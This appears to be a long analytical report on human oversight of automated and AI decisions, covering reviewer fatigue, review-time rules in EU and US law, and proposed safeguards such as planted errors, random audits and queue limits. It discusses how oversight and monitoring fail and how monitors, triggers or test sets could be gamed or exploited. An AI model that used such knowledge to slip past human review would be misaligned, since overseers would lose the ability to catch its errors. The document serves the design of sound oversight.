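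In English breast screening, readers called back fewer women the longer they worked without a break. Two women with equally borderline mammograms could therefore receive different answers depending on how long the reader had been working. The woman whose mammogram is read later isn't necessarily worse off, since many recalls are false alarms, but her place in the batch is no reason to treat her differently.

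Methods that allow for reviewers' tiredness can create a similar difference by design. FALCON, for example, may send only the earlier of two equally difficult cases to a person. This can reduce errors overall, but it would break any promise an office had made to give everyone an equal chance of human review.

The order of cases also affects whether such differences harm a particular group. If the order is random, the disadvantage should even out between groups over time. If the Israeli parole judges did become harsher as they tired, which is disputed, prisoners without lawyers would have suffered most, because their cases were usually heard last before a break.

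Deferral can also make people wait longer. In the hypothetical benefits office, the system decides most claims immediately, but 34% of group B wait for a person, compared with 18% of group A. If reviewers need three weeks to reach a deferred claim and claimants aren't paid while they wait, group B will wait longer for payment on average.

### Who takes the blame

Holding a person accountable for an automated decision is fair only if that person had a real chance to change it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for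 ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish's cases were accidents, but something similar can happen in an office. For example, a reviewer who has to sign 100 rulings in a six-hour day, when a proper check takes 20 minutes, has time to check only 18 of them. If one of the other 82 turns out to be wrong, an investigator can truthfully say that the reviewer had the file, the authority to reject the ruling and enough time to find that particular mistake. But the reviewer didn't have time to check every file and couldn't know in advance which ones contained errors.

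Corrêa and colleagues recognise this danger. They call the staff who carry out oversight "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain" and argue that the Act specifies too little of what their employers must organise. They also describe two purposes of legal liability: compensating victims and deterring harm. Blaming the reviewer serves neither purpose well. Few employees could afford to compensate everyone affected by a faulty system, and a reviewer who slowed down to avoid mistakes would miss the quota, which managers set and could change.

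The AI Act doesn't establish who is liable when an AI system causes harm. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted court procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has not proposed a replacement, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Someone harmed by an automated decision may therefore find it easier to identify the person who signed it than to prove how the software or the workload contributed.

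Reviewers are sometimes partly to blame. After the crash in Tempe, the NTSB blamed both the test car operator's inattention and Uber's supervision. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, which looks like a moral crumple zone. But both had some control over what happened, and Uber's share of the responsibility didn't cancel hers.

An investigator dividing responsibility within an office would need to know how many cases the reviewer had that day, how long a proper check takes and who set the pace. A signature on the decision doesn't show any of this. Unusually, Cigna's internal records showed both the pace of review and the company's financial reason for it.

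## Rules that set times and triggers, and laws that do not

The state laws that required a doctor to review Cigna's rejections typically set no minimum time for the review. General laws on automated decisions don't set one either. The rules that do contain numbers mostly cover a single narrow job, such as checking X-ray images of luggage or taking back control of a car.

| Timing variable | Who the rule covers | Number | Purpose or evidence |
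|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | EU airport staff who X-ray cabin baggage | 20 minutes of images, then at least 10 minutes without | Presumably attention; in a field study, screeners allowed up to an hour did equally well |
| Time on task | British air traffic controllers | Two hours, then a 30-minute break | Fatigue |
| Time on task | US control tower staff | Ten hours in a row | Fatigue |
| Time per case | US technicians who examine cell samples | 100 slides in no less than eight hours | Press reports of rushed cancer tests |
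| Review rate | The same US laboratories | At least 10% of cervical samples read as normal | Finding missed disease |
| Response window | Drivers of cars with automated lane keeping | At least ten seconds to respond | Time to take over, with an automatic stop as backup |
| Response window | EU firms that trade by algorithm | An alert within five seconds | Helping staff notice unexpected trading |
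| Deadline after a request | People who work through platforms in the EU | A reply within two weeks | Quick redress; the Commission first proposed one week |

### Limits on how long people watch

Under the EU's detailed aviation security rules, Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, a person who screens cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch and must then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

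The decline in Mackworth-style experiments begins to level off at about twenty minutes. But the limit may be stricter than necessary for people who control their own pace, since screeners who chose their own breaks did equally well in stretches of up to an hour. The condition about uninterrupted flow has better support, because detection fell when bags came through quickly.

Air traffic controllers have longer limits. Britain's long-standing scheme for their hours requires a break of at least 30 minutes after no more than two hours of operational duty. Where traffic is light and comes in bursts, controllers may work for up to four hours, followed by a proportionately longer break. In the United States, federal rules stop tower controllers from working more than ten hours in a row except in an emergency, but don't limit how long they can work between breaks within a shift. After a panel of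 sleep specialists reported on controllers' fatigue in 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration announced that controllers would also get at least ten hours off between shifts, and 12 before a midnight shift.

The British and airport rules both relax when there is less work. This makes sense at an airport, because screeners have nothing to look at when no bags are coming through. But someone must still watch a quiet radar screen, and Mackworth's volunteers got worse at monitoring a display where very little happened. An office that applied the British rule to people monitoring a reliable automated system could give the longest watches to those whose attention is most likely to drift.

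Under EU Implementing Regulation 2017/373, each organisation that provides air traffic control must set its own maximum time that controllers can work without a break, and its own limits on shifts and night work. It must consult the controllers when setting these limits. The regulation gives no figures, so a busy airport and a quiet one can have different limits.

### A daily limit on cases

One of the few rules that come close to a minimum time per case applies to American medical laboratories. In 1987 The Wall Street Journal reported that some laboratories were rushing technicians through cervical smears and missing cancers. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the following year. Under the resulting regulations, a technician may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread those 100 over at least eight hours. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may look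 at 50 at most.

The average is 4.8 minutes per slide. Because the rule limits the day's total, a technician can still spend two minutes on an easy slide and ten on a hard one, which a minimum time per slide would make difficult. Under the regulations, 100 slides is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a performance target. A supervisor must set each technician's own limit based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months.

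Regulators had to adapt the count when machines began to select parts of a slide for a technician to examine. Under federal guidance, a slide counts as half if the technician checks only the machine's selections, one if the technician examines the whole slide, and one and a half if the technician does both. A technician who checked only the machine's selections could therefore review 200 slides in eight hours, at 2.4 minutes each. Whether that is safe depends on how often the machine leaves out abnormal cells, because the technician won't see them however long the check takes.

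Under the same regulations, a qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical samples that technicians have read as normal, and must do so before the laboratory reports its results. The laboratory has to choose some of these samples at random and others from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Reviewing the high-risk cases should find more missed disease per hour, while reviewing the random ones can reveal errors that nobody expected.

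### Seconds to respond

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that stay in their lane without the driver steering or watching the road. It originally applied at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment adopted in 2022 raised this to 130. When the system is about to reach its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down and stops, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the signal began before it starts doing so. If there is a severe fault, it may start at once.

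The long tail of takeover times suggests that ten seconds would be too short for some drivers, but the regulation allows for drivers who do not respond in time. For a handover known in advance, such as at the end of a motorway, the system must warn the driver early enough for the car to stop by itself before that point. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest the regulation allows for this kind of stop, takes another 163 metres, so the warning has to come more than half a kilometre ahead.

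The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. This check happens during the drive, when a warning can still help, whereas Uber's recordings in Tempe were rarely watched.

In financial trading, the EU sets a time limit for automated systems to alert staff. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a technical standard under the MiFID II law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to monitor that trading in real time. Their systems must alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event. Staff must then act "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

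A fast alert is useful only if someone recognises it as an alert. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

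### Two weeks to answer a worker

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who finds work through an app, such as a driver or courier. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and the worker can then ask for a review. The platform must send a reasoned written reply without undue delay and within two weeks.

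The European Commission's 2021 proposal gave most platforms one week and let member states give smaller ones two. The final text gives every platform two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Two weeks is a long time for a driver who can't earn, so the directive's requirement that a person make the original decision may matter more than the review. But the directive doesn't set how long that person must spend on the decision. A platform could meet the review deadline with a well-written reply defending a decision that someone made in ten seconds. The directive does require platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, and to give them the training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects those people from dismissal for doing so.

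### What the AI Act asks of providers and employers

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it safely.

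Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not list time as a requirement, though a regulator could reasonably treat time as part of "support", since training and authority are of little use to someone with three seconds per case. But the article gives employers no way to tell whether three minutes is enough, and critics have faulted the Act on fairness grounds for leaving this open.

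Some users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Article 27 requires them to describe how long and how often they intend to use the system, and how people will oversee it. An inspector could use these descriptions to estimate the reviewers' workload. For example, if an agency expected 4,000 decisions a day and had assigned two people to review them all, each decision would get about 11 seconds in a six-hour day.

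The Act does set a number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. At least two competent people must separately verify every match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the two-person rule may not apply to many of the uses that could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

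A second person adds more when the two work independently. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, one false match in 100 gets past both, compared with ten if the second person simply follows the first. The Act's preamble suggests that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough, and that one of the two people could be the system's operator. A log can show that two people pressed a button, and perhaps how much time passed between them, but not whether the second had already heard the first one's opinion.

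These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The delay arose partly because technical standards were not ready. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them, with human oversight as one of the topics. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems. A standard or guideline for one kind of system could supply the figures the Act leaves out.

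### When a person's involvement counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation normally has one month to tell them what it has done about the request, and can extend this by two more months for complex or numerous requests.

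Human involvement therefore matters both before and after a decision. If a person plays a real part beforehand, the decision isn't "solely" automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If nobody does, a person may have to review the decision afterwards. Organisations have an incentive to claim that a person was involved beforehand, because that avoids the restrictions. Uber argued this in the Amsterdam court.

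European regulators adopted guidelines in 2018 to stop organisations from inventing human involvement. The involvement must be more than "a token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't set a minimum review time, but national authorities have since explained why time matters.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, lists time among the means a reviewer needs in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. It gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day. In an eight-hour day, that means reading and analysing 21 pages a minute, which the authority considers generally unfeasible. Other duties would leave even less time. An inspector could do the same calculation for any office from the number of cases, the length of the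 files and the hours of work, even if the law sets no minimum review time.

AEPD also points out that some decisions take effect before anyone could intervene. If software stops a passenger from boarding a flight, the plane may leave before a reviewer opens the case. Even an airline with plenty of competent reviewers couldn't help that passenger in time unless a person were available at the gate or the software made its decision well before departure.

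The Dutch authority also discussed review time in a draft for consultation, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). It warned that less time makes human intervention less meaningful, but said there is "no ideal time unit" because the time needed depends on the context. It suggested that organisations ask how much time reviewers usually have, how that compares with the nature of the decision, and whether reviewers must complete a minimum number of cases a day. Such a minimum puts an upper limit on the average time per case, the reverse of the American laboratory rule.

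Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also considered when a person should step in. If a reviewer only checks a finished output, the decision has in effect already been made, although a thorough analysis at that point can still be meaningful. Someone who draws a conclusion from separate pieces of information has more influence than someone who sees that software has labelled a pupil a "slacker". The draft proposed having reviewers make some decisions before the algorithm does and comparing the results.

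On triggers, the draft suggested mixing cases the algorithm had selected with others chosen at random, so reviewers couldn't assume that every person in the queue was there for a reason. In fraud work, this would mean examining some people whom nothing had marked as suspicious. Elsewhere, the draft recognised that asking people for more information can itself burden them.

### The European checklist

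In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a list of questions about working conditions. EU institutions can use it to assess their own systems, but the EDPS stresses that it is not a formal test of compliance.

Under the checklist, an institution should limit operators' workload for each shift, keep them free of other tasks while they oversee a system, and require "cool-down" periods for those who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. More than one person should independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. The checklist also includes measures such as operators' average reaction time and how accurately and quickly they respond to planted errors.

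Parasuraman's experiments support keeping people free of other tasks. The case for compulsory breaks is weaker, given the results from English mammogram readers. But reading mammograms differs from deciding whether to remove a child from a family, and the EDPS also gives operators' well-being as a reason for the cool-down periods.

The checklist includes a check for a workload limit but doesn't specify what the limit should be, so an institution that allowed 500 complex cases per shift could tick the box. The only percentage it suggests is 10%, the same rate as in the American laboratory rule, but only as an example of the share of decision logs that auditors might sample. Auditors who sample logs afterwards can't prevent the first harm, and a 10% sample may be too small to catch rare errors. If 10,000 decisions include 20 serious errors, a random 10% sample would contain about two of them.

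If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS says the institution should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks. This is a useful warning against covering up a bad system with extra staff. Applied too literally, however, it would also count against a system that correctly identifies many hard cases and hands them to people. A system that decides 60% of claims reliably and defers the rest may be safer than one that decides them all.

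### Colorado makes time a matter of evidence

Colorado's legislature passed a law on automated decisions in May 2026 to replace an earlier act. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

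Colorado's AI law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that having a person review each output does not exempt an employer. The adopted rules go further and presume this influence whenever the tool produces something like a score or ranking and the employer looks at it before or during the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the evidence an employer can use to rebut the presumption, including evidence that the person deciding "had the time reasonably necessary" to analyse substantial information other than the tool's output. The person also needs the authority and expertise to do that analysis.

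Review time therefore helps determine whether the law covers the tool. In the rules' example, a manager looks at work samples and interviews each candidate, but also sees their scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence of the review can probably rebut it. A manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate has no such evidence.

A "reasonably necessary" standard, unlike a fixed number of minutes, allows for the fact that reading a one-page application takes less time than comparing portfolios. But employers won't know in advance how much time a regulator would accept, and many will have no record of how long their managers spent. Staney says that in 20 years in recruiting he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision, although companies did track how fast recruiters worked.

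The rules also accept evidence that the employer has made a decision contrary to the tool's output. This evidence is easy to check but hard to interpret, because a careful reviewer will rarely disagree with a very accurate tool, and an employer could produce a few disagreements on purpose.

California's rules take effect on the same day, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. California's rules apply only if a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them by having a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These requirements don't mention time either, although nobody could do the analysis properly without enough of it.

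### Review on request in Colorado

Under Colorado's law, people who receive an unfavourable decision from a covered process can request a "meaningful human review". The company must confirm the request within ten days and finish the review within 45 days. Staney notes that the company may not use AI to assist in the review. The company has to offer a review only as far as is commercially reasonable, but it must give specific evidence if it refuses on that ground.

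Under the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers must not steer the result. The company must keep a record of the evidence, the reasons and the "review timestamps".

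Timestamps could reveal a pace like the one in Cigna's records if they record when the reviewer opened the file as well as when the review ended. The written reasons are a useful second check because the draft requires them to refer to the particular evidence, not just the tool's general logic.

In the draft, a review counts as meaningful if it could change the outcome, and what that involves depends on the complaint. In one example, a landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations. The software lacked the information that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Checking whether the software worked properly would achieve nothing, so the reviewer has to consider the new evidence. In another example, a shop refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the applicant's credit score was too low, and no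 further review is necessary.

Both reviews start with the same kind of request, but the second might take five minutes and the first several hours. A 45-day deadline can cover both, but a fixed review time couldn't. Under that deadline, though, another tenant could move into the flat on day 20. The Colorado Department of Law's draft therefore required companies to suspend the unfavourable outcome during the review where possible. A landlord can let a tenant stay for a few more weeks, but an employer who needs somebody to start on Monday can't easily leave the job open.

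Enforcement may start after the law takes effect. The AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The company had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion. The rules become final 20 days after publication. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

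### Arizona and the individual claim

Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 and in effect since July 2026, addresses the problem at Cigna more directly. Before a health insurer denies a claim as not medically necessary, its medical director must review the denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include software as well as a nurse.

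The word "individually" rules out the batch signing that former Cigna employees described. It also sets the trigger and the review rate, since every denial on these grounds must go to a doctor. Approvals don't need this review, so an insurer can still use software to pay claims quickly. A wrongly approved claim costs the insurer money but doesn't leave a patient with the bill.

The law sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of denials per doctor. A medical director who opened each file, glanced at the software's recommendation and signed could say that he or she had reviewed it individually. A regulator would then have to show that the doctor had not exercised independent judgment, which is much harder than counting minutes. Records of how quickly the doctor worked could help, since nobody could plausibly say they had made an independent medical judgment in 1.2 seconds, but whether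 three minutes was enough would depend on the insurance claim.

### Why general laws leave the number out

No single minimum review time would suit every use. If a law required five minutes of human review for every automated decision, an airport screener could check only four bags in 20 minutes, too few for the airport to keep operating. Yet a reviewer could meet the same requirement by reading one of the Spanish authority's 100-page reports in five minutes. That is 20 pages a minute, almost the pace that the authority called unfeasible.

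The narrower rules avoid this because they regulate a unit that varies little, such as a slide or a minute spent at a radar screen. A "decision" under the GDPR or the AI Act could be anything from a blocked payment to a refused asylum claim, so lawmakers would need hundreds of separate numbers. They would also have to revise them whenever the systems changed, as American regulators did when machines began to select parts of a slide.

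A minimum review time may also become the normal time. The American laboratory regulations forbid managers to treat the daily maximum as a target, which suggests their drafters expected some to try. If a law required at least three minutes, an employer might allow only three, even for cases that obviously needed ten, and then cite the law when something went wrong.

But when a law leaves out the number, the person affected has to show that a review was inadequate without knowing what would have been adequate, and the employer usually holds all the records. Colorado's presumption shifts part of that burden to the employer. The EU's air traffic control law is also general, but it makes each organisation set its own limits and consult the people who will work under them, so an inspector at least has a figure to compare with the roster.

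## Proposals for safeguards and the objections to them

Most proposals for better oversight take up reviewers' time, so an office has to know how much it can spare. The hypothetical benefits office makes 10,000 automated decisions a day, and its trigger flags 1,140 of them, including 160 of the 200 wrong ones. If a rule required at least three minutes per review, the ten reviewers could handle at most 1,200 cases in a six-hour day. The flagged cases would take up 95% of that capacity, leaving time for only 60 other reviews.

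### A minimum or "sufficient" time per case

Corrêa and colleagues make three recommendations for applying the EU AI Act. Reviewers should have enough time to interpret an output and decide whether to reject it, based for instance on the state of the art in their field. Developers should design screens that let the organisations using a system choose when a person steps in and what triggers the intervention. Those organisations should write protocols for when and how long to review. The recommendations rest on legal argument and don't give a specific review time in minutes.

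In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper about AI systems that write, defend and test software, Ghanem (2026) proposes that organisations compare the time a competent reviewer needs with the time available before a decision must take effect. If the reviewer needs longer, Ghanem says, the organisation shouldn't use case-by-case approval for that kind of decision. Ghanem also suggests tracking the median review time and the length of the queue.

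A fixed minimum review time is simpler to enforce, but a reviewer can meet it by waiting. EDPS guidance defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, so idle waiting wouldn't count, but a timer measures only how long the reviewer took. Experiments with enforced delays have had mixed results.

A minimum review time also wastes time on easy cases. Suppose half of the flagged cases need one minute and the other half need five. The average is three minutes, so the ten reviewers can handle 1,200 cases a day. If every case must take at least three minutes, the average rises to four and they can handle only 900, which is 240 fewer than the trigger flags each day.

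The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests ways to notice when people have stopped checking. An employer could check whether reviews take longer when the work is more complex, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. In the benefits office, if reviewers were waiting idly, many reviews would probably end just after three minutes, however long the file.

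But reviewers who know about these measures can open documents without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the measures are subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. They also call this monitoring a form of workplace surveillance, because an employer could use the data to judge staff performance.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A three-minute timer is close to a checklist item. Finding out whether reviewers use the time well requires testing whether they catch errors.

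### A cap on daily cases

A cap of 120 cases per reviewer would also allow an average of three minutes per case, but it would let reviewers spend longer on hard cases, as the American limit on cell slides does. Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that reward people for reviewing as many cases as possible, but they don't propose a cap.

The main difficulty with limiting each reviewer to 120 cases a day is what to do with the 121st. Letting that decision take effect unreviewed lowers the review rate, and holding it until the next day may create a backlog. A reviewer could also still rush through 120 cases in a morning unless the cap, like the American rule, sets a minimum number of hours.

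### Breaks, rotation and shifts

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. They draw on earlier research about automation and recent accounts by users, but don't test these measures.

A ten-minute break in every hour would reduce the benefits office's capacity from 1,200 reviews a day to 1,000, leaving 140 flagged cases unreviewed each day. That might be worthwhile if accuracy would otherwise fall sharply, but English mammogram readers who chose their own breaks showed no significant fall in detection over long sessions.

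If rotation includes periods of work without AI, reviewers also practise the underlying task, and the office can compare their decisions with the system's. In a flight simulator, ten minutes of manual control improved people's later monitoring. Unassisted work takes longer, however, so the office would need more staff or fewer flagged cases.

Some people argue that such measures are unnecessary because users will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects on people. Their reply shows that supervising an agent is harder than judging a search result, but it leaves open whether people can learn to do it better.

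### Planted errors

Test cases with planted errors give more direct evidence that a reviewer is checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer could give them a break, a different task or more training. Only reviewers who seemed to need a break would then have to take one.

A single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer is tired, though. A good reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors and receives five a day would still miss at least one on 41% of days. If every miss led to a break, this reviewer would get one on all of those days without being unusually tired. Using several weeks of results would be fairer. For a reviewer who catches about 80%, an office needs roughly 60 planted errors, or 12 working days at five a day, to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points.

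Giving all ten reviewers five planted errors a day would use 50 of the office's 60 spare reviews. The office would also have to remove the errors before they affected a real claimant. In experiments, planted targets mainly improved detection of similar targets, so the errors would have to vary. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and changing them regularly, because anyone who learns their contents can prepare for them.

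A good score on planted errors can still be misleading if the reviewer and the system find the same cases difficult. Ghanem adapts a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee developed in 1985 for computer programs that fail on the same inputs. Let *b* be the chance that the system gets a particular case wrong, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses the error. The share of all cases in which an error gets past both is

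average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors in the same cases that the system tends to get wrong. More errors then get through than the system's average error rate and the reviewer's average miss rate would suggest. To measure this, Ghanem divides the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. If a reviewer misses 30% of the system's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and an office that looked only at the planted errors would underestimate the real miss rate by a factor of three.

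The office can find the ratio only if someone thoroughly rechecks a sample of decisions, because otherwise it would not know which of the system's errors the reviewer missed.

### A judgement before the output appears

Ghanem expects reviewers to make more of the same errors as the system when they see its output before making their own judgement. The proposed remedy is to record reviewers' judgements before they see the output. An organisation could check how many decisions have such a record and how often the reviewer disagreed with the system. Corrêa and colleagues support the same arrangement, as do Mitchell and colleagues, who point out that it leaves a record for auditors.

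This proposal has more direct experimental support than most of the others, but the results are mixed. The benefit can disappear once people see the output, so the office would need to keep the first judgement and investigate disagreements.

Deciding before seeing the system's answer can also take as long as doing the whole task without AI. A reviewer in a hurry can enter a quick guess to unlock the answer. When a trigger selects the cases, being in the queue suggests that something may be wrong with a case. Hiding the system's answer doesn't remove that hint unless the office mixes in ordinary cases, which uses more of its spare review capacity.

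### Fewer triggers, chosen with more care

Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce. They propose using automated checks for anything that needs no judgement and grouping related actions so that a reviewer can assess them together. This should reduce interruptions, although a very large group could be as hard to review as a long series of prompts.

A small study suggests that experts dislike checking every AI decision. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three specialists in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

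Participants had more positive views of looking for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrating on borderline grades, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Letting reviewers choose their own cases carries a risk, because the tests they enjoy marking may not be the ones most likely to contain errors. The findings concern how participants experienced the work, so they don't show which approach caught the most errors.

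Ghanem proposes five criteria for choosing triggers: how much harm a wrong action could do, whether someone can reverse it, how quickly it must happen, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. Under these criteria, the benefits office might have a person review every decision to stop a claimant's payments, since a claimant who loses a home can't easily get it back.

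Reviewing every decision that stops a payment could add many cases. If 600 of the day's decisions stop a payment and the existing trigger already flags 68 of them, the office would have 532 more cases to review. That is nearly nine times its spare capacity, so the office would have to stop reviewing many less serious decisions.

Corrêa and colleagues want organisations to be able to adjust triggers because they know more than the developer about the people affected. But an organisation could use this freedom to save money by raising the threshold until it needed very few reviewers. Ghanem would require a named person to authorise any expansion of what the system can do without individual approval, and would require that decision to be recorded.

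### Random samples alongside risk triggers

Reviewing only the cases that a trigger flags can't reveal the errors it misses. In the benefits office, 40 of the 8,860 decisions that no person sees are wrong. If the office used all 60 spare reviews on a random sample of these 8,860, it would find at most about one error every four working days.

Reviewing the 60 cases just below the trigger's threshold would turn up nearly two errors a day, about seven times as many as the random sample. A manager who counted only the errors found would therefore drop the random sample. But reviewers can't learn from cases near the threshold how often the system is wrong when its risk score is low, and those errors may be concentrated in one group of claimants.

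After 60 working days, the random sample would contain 3,600 decisions and about 16 errors. That is enough for a rough estimate of the overall error rate but not for a reliable comparison between small groups. The office could sample more decisions from groups it was worried about, but their members would then face more scrutiny.

### What happens when the queue grows

A team that can review 1,200 flags a day and usually receives 1,140 is working at 95% of capacity, which leaves little room for busy days. If the daily number typically varies by about 10%, it will exceed 1,200 on about three days in ten. One absent reviewer would also reduce capacity to 1,080, below the usual 1,140.

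Suppose that a change in the law increases automated decisions by 20%, to 12,000 a day, for ten working days. At the same error rate, 240 decisions a day would be wrong, and the trigger would flag 1,368 cases a day. Reviewers could check only 1,200 of them, so the backlog would reach 1,680 by the end of the tenth day. Once volume returned to normal, reviewers could check 60 extra cases a day, and clearing the backlog would take another 28 working days.

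The table compares the office's choices under the square-root model of review time and the assumption that reviewers overturn 10% of the sound decisions they see.

| Choice | Flags per 12,000 decisions | Time per flag | Errors caught, of 240 | Waiting after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the minimum and let flagged cases wait | 1,368 | 3 minutes | 171, some of them late | 1,680 flagged cases |
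| Add two reviewers | 1,368 | 3 minutes 9 seconds | 173 | None |
| Narrow the trigger | 1,198 | 3 minutes | 165 | None |
| Drop the minimum | 1,368 | 2 minutes 38 seconds | 164 | None |
| Slow the whole system | 1,368 | 3 minutes | 171, some of them late | 14,740 undecided claims |

Two more reviewers would solve the problem and, on ordinary days, raise the average time per flag to nearly four minutes. But the office would have to train them before the surge, so it would be paying for capacity it didn't always need.

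Narrowing the trigger is a temporary measure with little downside in this example. It removes about 170 flags a day, only six of which are on wrong decisions. Reviewers catch almost the same number of errors as they would if the office kept every flag and allowed shorter reviews, but they wrongly overturn about 17 fewer sound decisions a day. With a less accurate trigger, the extra missed errors would do more harm.

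If the office lets flagged cases wait, a case that arrives at the peak will wait about a day and a half, which may be acceptable for a change of address but not for an emergency payment. Slowing the whole system makes far more people wait, including thousands whose decisions no reviewer was going to examine. A general slowdown makes more sense when decisions take effect before review and the harm is hard to undo.

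The office could set a limit in advance. If flagged cases must reach a reviewer within five working days, the backlog can't exceed 6,000 cases. When it reaches that limit, the software could stop issuing refusals but continue to approve straightforward claims. Such a rule would require monitoring the queue and regularly testing how quickly people can halt the system, both of which Ghanem recommends.

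Halting automated decisions can also do harm. Claimants may need an answer before they can pay rent, and someone who understood the rule for halting could submit suspicious claims to trigger a shutdown. In cybersecurity, where delay can help an attacker, Ghanem favours letting the system take quick, reversible actions without approval. A benefits office could make provisional payments during a halt, provided it could afford to lose some of the money.

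### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

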